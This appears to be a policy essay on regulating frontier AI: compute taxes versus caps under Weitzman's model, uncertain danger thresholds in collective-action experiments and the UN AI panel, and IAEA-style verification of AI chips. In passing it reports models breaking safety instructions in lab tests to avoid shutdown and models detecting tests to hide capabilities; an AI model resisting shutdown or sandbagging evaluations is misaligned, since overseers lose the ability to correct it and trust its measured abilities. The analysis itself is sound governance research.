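A regulator can limit a harmful activity by capping the amount or by charging for each unit. If it knows all the costs and benefits, it can get the same result either way. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two methods when the regulator is unsure how much reductions will cost.

Suppose a regulator expects that, once polluters have cut 10 units of pollution, cutting one more would cost them $100 and prevent $100 of harm. It can order a cut of 10 units or charge $100 for each unit of pollution. The cost of cutting each unit then turns out to be $20 higher or lower than expected, with equal probability. The next table shows how much polluters cut under each policy if costs are higher, and the average loss across both cases compared with the best possible choice.

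| | Best cut | Cut under the cap | Cut under the charge | Average loss from the cap | Average loss from the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises by $8 with each unit of pollution, costs by $2 with each unit cut | 8 | 10 | 0 | $20 | $320 |
| Harm rises by $2 with each unit of pollution, costs by $8 with each unit cut | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | $20 | $1.25 |

In the first row, polluters respond to the higher costs by paying the charge and cutting nothing, just where extra pollution does the most damage. In the second, they adjust only a little, and the charge comes closer to the best cut than the cap does. Weitzman's general formula is

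advantage of the charge = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² is the average squared error in the estimate of the cost of an extra unit, c is how fast that cost rises, and b is how fast the harm rises. A charge is better when c is larger than b. But when costs rise very steeply, polluters cut almost the same amount under either system, so the choice hardly matters. When costs are nearly flat, a charge can go wrong by an enormous amount, so Weitzman thinks planners will often prefer a cap as the safer choice. His example is a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming, where a small error matters a great deal.

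An extra ton of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the one before it, so Weitzman's formula generally favours a charge over a cap for a single year's emissions. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) argues that Weitzman's case for caps assumes a fixed charge. If the state can raise the rate as harm increases, a charge is better even when harm rises steeply with emissions. This is right in principle, but a charge that rises sharply at a danger threshold works much like a cap, and the state still has to know where the threshold is.

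### Charging for AI training

Several writers have proposed charges on the computing power used to develop AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, suggests taxing training runs at a rate that rises with their size. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the computing power that companies use for research, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

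Nobody has measured either slope in Weitzman's formula for these proposals, so applying it to them requires inference. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some level of capability, harm rises steeply and a cap is safer than a price. A comment on *Data Taxation*, a proposal to tax training data, argues that AI risk, unlike the harm from driving, doesn't grow in proportion to the number of participants, because the first company to train a more capable model adds somewhat more risk than each company that follows with a similar one. A flat rate per unit of computing power would therefore charge the leader too little and the followers too much.

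Companies may also respond to incentives unpredictably. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. If a head start mattered half as much for winning the market, they would put in 8 percent, and if it mattered twice as much, 95 percent. Gan does not model a charge, but the results suggest that a regulator who misjudged the value of a lead could set a charge that stopped most research or hardly any. A breakthrough might also make restraint more expensive just as it made the next model more dangerous. Weitzman shows that when the costs and benefits of restraint rise together, this favours a cap over a charge.

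The case for a charge is stronger if nobody knows where the danger begins. The expected harm then rises gradually over a wide range, and a cap set in the wrong place could block useful technology or take effect too late. A charge would at least give companies a reason to cut back throughout that range. On balance, a cap seems the better protection against catastrophe, with a charge below it to discourage growth and raise money.

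A charge has practical problems too. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a company may treat a tax as a fee and carry on, that governments can rarely estimate the harm from one more unit, and that computing can move abroad. Safety research also needs computing power. According to *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a model of competing developers, more expensive computing improves safety only under certain conditions, for instance if safety work needs a growing share of computing power as AI advances. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a two-industry example in which a small charge on AI capacity raises or lowers welfare depending on which industry pays.

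Weitzman's objection to negotiating quantities may be less serious for AI, because a ceiling on the size of any training run is a single number that could apply to everyone. Governments could negotiate it on an "I will if you will" basis, much like a common carbon price. But the ceiling would restrain the leading developers first, so the country with the most to lose would probably be the one best able to punish the countries that voted for it.

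## Scientific panels and the location of the danger line

Governments usually ask scientists where to set a cap on emissions or AI training. The answer also changes what each government stands to gain by holding back. If every government knows exactly how much pollution would trigger a disaster, each may stay below that amount out of self-interest, without a tariff or fine. If scientists can only place the threshold somewhere in a wide range, the same governments may do very little, even though they all believe in the danger.

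### What one unit of restraint buys

Suppose ten countries will each lose 15 unless together they cut at least 150 units of pollution. Cutting one unit costs a country 1 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.05, so its net cost is 0.95. If each country cuts 15 units, the total is exactly 150. A country that then cut one unit fewer would save 0.95 but lose 15, so none does. Barrett worked out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* and wrote that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement".

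Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 units. One more unit lowers the chance of disaster by a single percentage point. That is worth 0.15 to the country that cuts it, which will not pay 0.95 for it. The ten together would gain 2 from the same unit, twice what it costs, so as a group they would like to go all the way to 200. Each of them still does better by leaving the work to the others. A country keeps to its share only if

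loss from the disaster ÷ width of the range ≥ net cost of one unit of restraint

With these figures, the widest range that can sustain cooperation is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 units. The limit grows in proportion to the loss, so a disaster ten times as bad would raise it to 158 units. Even within the limit, the countries face a coordination game, as they did under the Montreal trade ban. None will start cutting alone, so they need to talk before they act.

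### Testing the idea on students

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran a simple version of this problem with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected less than €120, half of its combined money, its members risked losing everything they had kept. When the risk was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did when the risk was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

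A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. In a group that paid nothing, a student could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Students facing the highest risk therefore had a strong reason to succeed, but half of their groups failed, mostly by a small amount. The students could see one another's payments but could not discuss them.

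Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let the players communicate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and had them buy poker chips for their group. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, everyone in it lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

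When the students knew their group needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In half of these groups the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, and only four had reduced its probability at all. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average group proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy, where governments agree on a goal, pledge less than it requires and may then deliver less than they pledged.

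In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how narrow the range has to be by comparing five versions of the game, with ten groups in each. The net cost of an expensive chip was €0.95 in every version.

| Possible threshold (chips) | Protection one more chip buys its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
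|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, where the formula puts the limit. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they are probably the same groups, so they do not count as a replication. But the middle rows, the ones that test the theory, are new.

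Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall to nearly zero, and that it never can. The 2014 results allow slightly more uncertainty, about 5 percent either way, but climate science is far less precise than that. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could become unstable at any carbon dioxide concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million.

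In these games, German students played for a few euros. The players were all alike and the loss came within the hour, whereas countries differ widely and the politicians who decide may be gone when the damage arrives. The students also knew the exact odds. In other experiments, groups did even worse when the odds were unknown, as they usually are in reality. However, groups that face an uncertain threshold tend to contribute more than groups that face no threshold. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later game in which players who could share their feelings and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free-riders ignored the messages. The experiments are good evidence that the width of the range matters, but the figure of 15.8 applies only to the German game, because it depends on the payoffs and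 on every value in the range being equally likely.

### The climate panel

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, through two United Nations bodies, to give them a shared account of the science. Every six or seven years, several hundred volunteer scientists review published research for the panel, which does no research of its own. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. The full reports run to thousands of pages. The scientists also draft a short summary for policymakers, and delegates from the member governments go through it line by line until they all accept every sentence. The scientists attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report.

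This procedure gives each government something close to a veto over the summary. After the 2014 session, the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because they removed anything that made even one government uncomfortable. The chapter was unchanged, but far fewer people read it.

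Approval also helps because a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily dispute it at the next climate summit, and every government knows that the others have accepted it. Governments need this shared knowledge when each will hold back only if the others do. A government that believes in a threshold but suspects that its rivals don't has little reason to restrain itself.

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped start the negotiations that produced the UN climate convention two years later. In 1995 the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. A special report in 2018 found that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, and many governments adopted that date as a target. Yet emissions kept rising for most of the period from 1990 to 2021.

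The IPCC has never located a single danger line, because the research describes risks that grow with warming and tipping points with wide error bars. Governments chose 2°C themselves, but in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord they attributed it to "the scientific view". Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the literature contained many views, all uncertain. They think negotiators wanted the number to come from science because a line drawn by politicians would not have been credible. The formula predicts weak action after such an agreement, but the cost of replacing fossil fuels and the influence of the companies that sell them would also explain much of it.

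### The United Nations panel on AI

The UN now has a similar body for AI. Governments agreed in 2024 to create it, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out how it would work. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend policies. It is not allowed to cover military AI, so it cannot assess the use of AI that rival states may fear most.

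The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United States and China have two members each. Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not submit its text to governments for approval. It can therefore publish quickly and keep passages that a government might dislike, but no government has endorsed its findings.

In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI could bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and education, but that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and some models have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. No outsider verifies the risk thresholds that developers set for themselves.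 The panel also described an "evidence dilemma," in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may be too late by the time they have it.

Annual reports are slow compared with the pace of AI progress. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows three- to eightfold between reports. The panel can issue shorter briefs in the meantime, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

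The panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society that lasts up to two days a year. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) puts the number above 170. The Dialogue's chairs write a summary, but the meeting produces no binding rules. The chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities before the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) complain that the scientists and the diplomats still work separately, and want a formal channel between them before the New York meeting.

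The American government opposes both the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the United States demanded a vote on the appointment of the members in February 2026 and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate AI, but a finding that AI is dangerous beyond some point would strengthen the case for rules.

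China voted in favour, as did Russia and most American allies, Newsday reported. China asked the panel to make a core issue of capacity-building, or help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Capacity-building matters a great deal to most UN members, but it doesn't help locate a danger line. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) had expected deep cooperation between the United States and China to be difficult inside the UN, and they prefer a looser network of smaller groups.

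The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 percent, according to the panel. A danger line that 117 countries accept will therefore have little effect on frontier AI development unless the United States and China also accept it. The panel may also be short-lived, since the General Assembly can reconsider its mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

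### Does AI have a danger line?

Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a list of red lines for AI at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the series that later produced the Venice statement. Two of them are that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, Maria Ressa presented a call at the UN for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it. A capability threshold is a more technical version of the same idea, a test result or an ability that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.

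Unlike the 150 chips, none of these marks a known point of disaster. The AI panel could not say how much AI has raised the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, or under what conditions one might follow. There is also no single scale on which to place the line. A model's score depends on the test, and some models can detect when they are being tested and could hide their capabilities. Scores also change quickly. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, the best result rose from 22.6 to 83.1 percent in about a year, so a model could cross a line on that scale between one Dialogue and the next.

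One term in the formula, the size of the loss, is encouraging. Suppose a government thinks an AI catastrophe would be 100 times as bad for it as giving up one further step in capability. If it is certain that the danger lies somewhere in the next 100 steps, it has reason to stop now. But a government that sees only a one-in-ten chance that the danger exists at all will count a tenth of the loss, and it will stop only if the range is 10 steps or fewer. Uncertainty about whether they would lose €10 or €20 had little effect on Barrett and Dannenberg's students, but Milinski's students did not cooperate when told that they would probably lose nothing. The dispute over AI is partly about whether the danger exists, so evidence that it is real may do as much for cooperation as evidence about where it begins.

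Governments can set limits before scientists locate the danger line. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares AI policy today to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. Governments choose speed limits by judgement, since no scientist has found a speed at which driving suddenly becomes deadly, and the limits work because drivers know exactly where the fines begin. A treaty could set limits for AI in the same way. If every party knows it will lose access to chips or markets for crossing an agreed line, there is almost no uncertainty about the penalty, however uncertain the danger remains. Governments set the Montreal Protocol's first limits by this kind of judgement and tightened them later.

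Governments agreed on the 2°C target without the penalty, so a country that did too little lost nothing, and the physical danger was too vague to deter anyone. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion and recommend measures like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Red lines for AI would probably also fail to deter countries if they were only declarations.

A line drawn by judgement also has to be easy to recognise. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that "no nuclear weapons" is a limit that enemies can settle on without discussion, while "only a few" leads to argument about how many. The ban on AI that copies itself without permission has some of this clarity. The ban on self-improvement is less clear, because AI reportedly already writes about three-quarters of new code at AI developers, and people would disagree about how much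 human approval is enough. Thresholds in computing power are easier to check but only loosely related to danger.

Somebody still has to choose the line. The lower end of the plausible range is the safer choice, but it requires the most restraint, and every government with a strong AI industry will press for a higher figure. The UN panel can publish the range and the reasons for it, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend a number. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds before release, which would take the decision away from the developer. Governments would then have to let outsiders examine their most valuable technology, and would need to know that no rival was training an undeclared model elsewhere.

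## Nuclear safeguards and the monitoring of AI computing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, has inspected nuclear material for more than half a century. It counts the material in most countries and looks for signs that a government is turning it into weapons. Several researchers want to monitor the chips that train AI models in a similar way, so that a government that limits its own AI development can see whether its rivals are doing the same. Such a system can work without catching every breach, though how many it has to catch depends on what a government could gain by cheating.

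### How much detection is enough

A government that secretly breaks an agreement gains G if nobody notices and loses L if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, it can expect (1 − p) × G − p × L from cheating. It does better to comply when

p > G / (G + L)

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives this condition for arms control and a version of it for Munich's public transport, where the necessary rate of ticket checks is the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors would need to check one trip in 20.

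If a government would gain 10 from an undetected breach and lose 30 if caught, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it would gain 1,000 and still lose only 30, the chance of detection must be about 97 percent. For a 25 percent chance to be enough again, the other parties would have to raise the penalty to 3,000.

The larger gain better represents an AI race in which leaders believe that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. Even inspectors who caught three out of four cheaters would not deter anyone. The penalty might also shrink, because a country with a decisive lead could ignore sanctions. Detecting a breach early therefore matters as much as being likely to detect it, because a cheater caught in the first weeks has not yet gained much.

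In *Part III* of a series on chips that can enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) work through an example of when cheating would be better than cooperating. They value continued cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and either defeat or catastrophe at 0, and assume that a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.35 times the cheater's chance of winning, so it is better than cooperating only if that chance is above 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent. If a race also has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is never better than cooperating. The example gives defeat by a rival the same value as catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie accept that a more realistic value could make cheating more tempting.

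Deterrence is also weaker than prevention. With a 25 percent chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway will go undetected three times in four. The parties to an agreement might accept that risk for a fishing quota, but not for an AI system that could escape control.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. Each government declares how much material it has and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it. Operators record how much material each plant holds, receives and ships. A plant that starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 250 should have 450 left. If inspectors measure only 446, somebody may have taken 4 kilograms, or the measurements may be off. At a plant that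 handles 5,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of half a percent amounts to 25 kilograms.

Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements around it. During inspections, inspectors count and weigh items, take samples and compare the results with the operator's records. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks to watch for, such as dummy fuel rods and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the visit.

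The agency plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a country to make one bomb. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal weapon parts. The last column gives the IAEA's standard targets for detecting a sudden diversion. These targets apply where the agency has not ruled out undeclared activities.

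| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

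The targets are a compromise between detecting a loss quickly and limiting inspection costs. A country that had prepared everything else in advance could shape stolen plutonium metal into weapon parts well before inspectors making monthly visits discovered the loss.

In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. The agency had mostly been checking whether countries' declarations were correct, and in 1993 it started work on ways to check whether they were also complete. The result was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement under which a country also reports on its nuclear research, uranium mines and equipment factories. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material at short notice and collect dust, which can carry traces of secret work. The agency now plans its inspections around everything it knows about a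 country, and by the end of 2019 it had such plans for 131 countries (IAEA 2020).

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq is the clearest case of safeguards failing to detect a secret nuclear programme. Inspectors regularly confirmed that Iraq's declared material was in place while it ran a large secret programme, partly in other buildings at the research centre where they made their checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes the failure partly to the IAEA's reliance on routine checks of declared facilities. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and they dismantled the programme. In March 2003 the IAEA correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived it, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

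In North Korea, samples from the inspectors' first visits, in 1992, did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA took the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants in 1994 but collapsed in 2002 over a secret uranium programme, which the inspectors had not been able to see. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By then, governments had known about the plutonium discrepancy for 14 years and had not agreed on a response strong enough to stop the weapons programme.

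Iran's case includes both kinds of failure. It hid two enrichment plants, which an opposition group and Western intelligence services exposed in 2002 and 2009. In a 2015 deal, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and accept closer monitoring. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran openly exceeded the limit and reached 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent used in bombs. The IAEA reported each step. Its inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed the facilities in June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

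Since then the agency has lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The agency estimates that it could supply up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attacks began first, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

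The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, which reflects missing information and is not evidence of a bomb. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war is definitively over. Military attacks have followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. A government that expects an inspection report to lead to air strikes has good reason to keep inspectors out.

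Across the three countries, the IAEA tracked declared material well but was worse at finding hidden sites, and governments often failed to act effectively on what it told them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises from most inspections, but AI inspectors would most need to visit two of them, the United States and China. Either country could also veto a Security Council response.

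### Why monitoring would start with chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI inspectors account for computing power. Measuring how dangerous each model is would be better, but no such measure exists, and a company can copy a model onto a few disks. Training and running a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months. Electricity has too many other uses to be a good proxy, and data and algorithms take up too little space for inspectors to find. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain that depends on ASML, TSMC and, for the fast memory that AI chips need, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

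Owners of large clusters would declare their chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer, which resemble the IAEA's concern with both correct and complete declarations:

1. Did the declared training and other work really happen as described?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do something that nobody declared?
4. Are there large clusters that nobody declared?

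A cheater will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden cluster only 20 percent of the time, the system as a whole has about a 20 percent chance of catching a cheater, which is too low even for the easier case above. Better checks at declared sites would not help until inspectors became better at finding hidden ones.

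### The layers of an AI inspection system

Baker and colleagues recommend several independent methods, so that a government would have to defeat all of them. They are at very different stages.

| Method | What it would reveal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export papers and customer checks | Who bought the chips | In use |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are where the owner says | In use on a small scale |
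| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | In use |
| Signal-delay checks | Roughly where a running chip is | Early versions |
| Random recall of chips | Whether the owner still has them nearby | Proposal, about a year to set up |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether chips did only the declared work | Research |
| Security features in chips | What software the chips ran | On sale, but not secure enough |
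| Flexible hardware guarantees | Whether chips followed agreed rules | Design |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Ready to start |

#### Tracking chips from factory to data centre

Supply-chain records are the easiest place to start tracking AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could identify most of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unexplained. These records are weak evidence on their own because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies.

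A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a key that only that chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or storage, and a capable government could try to distort the measurements.

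Location checks are advancing quickly because of the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia announced at the end of November that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act to this year's defence bill, which has not yet passed. Accounts of the act conflict. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement for location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the version a House committee passed in March did not force companies to install tracking.

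Another proposal is to ask an owner to send a few randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within a day or two. Data centres regularly replace broken chips, so the disruption would be small. The proposal would require an official register of who owns which chips, and no such register exists yet.

#### Inspecting sites and finding hidden ones

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the records and test whether machines work, but they also have to watch for fakes. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. They allege that the scheme used non-working replicas to fool inspectors, much like the dummy fuel rods that IAEA inspectors check for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to be continuous.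 Cameras could cover some of the time between visits, as they do at nuclear plants.

Inspectors at a declared site would also need to know what the chips had been doing. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, a total of 300,000 chip-days. Power meters indicate that the chips were busy for 294,000 of these, but the owner's declared work accounts for only 285,000. The missing 9,000 might be a measurement error or an undeclared project, as with the 4 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors could investigate by recording traffic between chips, or by rerunning a sample of the declared training to see whether it gives the same result. Baker and colleagues think such equipment could be fitted to existing data centres, but it needs considerable research before anyone could rely on it against a determined government.

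Satellites are the main tool for finding undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings and are much more common. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Even a large site might escape notice if a government worked hard to hide it. Finding hidden capacity is therefore probably the weakest part of the system, as it was for the IAEA in Iraq.

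#### Insiders

Insiders can reveal secret projects that monitoring instruments miss. If each person who knows of a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 insiders has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, compared with 10 percent for a project with ten. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews ready to use, though much depends on insiders' loyalty and fear of their government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also gives such methods a central place. It notes that models used only within a company are harder to monitor than released ones, so insiders may be the best source on them.

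*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed in May 2026, that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. But rewards can cause trouble for official inspectors. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the money might tempt IAEA staff to spy.

### Chips that report on themselves

Many AI chips already have two security features that could help with monitoring. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run a test that neither can spy on, so an inspector could check a model without being able to copy it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But chipmakers designed these features for commercial customers, and Baker and colleagues expect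 that attackers could break the current versions.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would use a separate processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant casing as the AI chip, to monitor what the chip does. The processor could simply report on the chip's work, or block work that breaks the agreed rules. Governments could change the rules through software updates that all the main parties had signed.

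If chips only report how they are used, every country keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, and a breach could set off a sudden race. If chips instead block forbidden work, a country that gets around the block gains a bigger advantage, because other countries' chips are still restricted.

Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could design it together, or that each side could supply its own processor and the chip would run only if both agreed. Inspectors would watch the factories and take random samples. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could spread fairly quickly once governments wanted it, but that a very high level of assurance would take longer. Chips already in use would still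 need some other form of monitoring.

If governments do not trust any of these methods, inspectors can verify that the chips are switched off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this wherever other checks are inadequate. Switching off the chips is simple and reliable, but as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, it also gives up their economic benefits, so countries would be less willing to agree to it.

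### Secrets and military targets

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) observes that ideal verification would reveal only whether a state was complying. If it also exposes military or commercial secrets, a state may prefer an arms race. The problem is worse for technologies with both civilian and military uses, because inspectors must look more closely to tell the uses apart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, and that the first agreements to limit nuclear arsenals, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence instead.

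The worry about trade secrets has fairly good technical answers. Inspectors could check only random racks in the largest clusters, and run tests on jointly guarded computers that release only a pass or a fail. It is harder to deal with the danger that a list of data centres could be used to choose targets for attack. Baker and colleagues reply that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each superpower could retaliate against an attack, whereas Iran could not deter the strikes on its nuclear sites. The United States and China are more like the superpowers in this respect, so the objection probably matters more for smaller countries.

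### Ordinary infrastructure and home-made chips

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor, because AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent that are spread across the world economy. This is true of the model, but a frontier training run still needs a great many chips. A stronger objection is that a data centre may both serve customers and train a forbidden model at different times, or that a developer may split a training run among several sites. Baker and colleagues count chips under one owner's control as a single cluster wherever they are, which in principle covers split training runs. In practice, inspectors would need the workload checks that are still in development.

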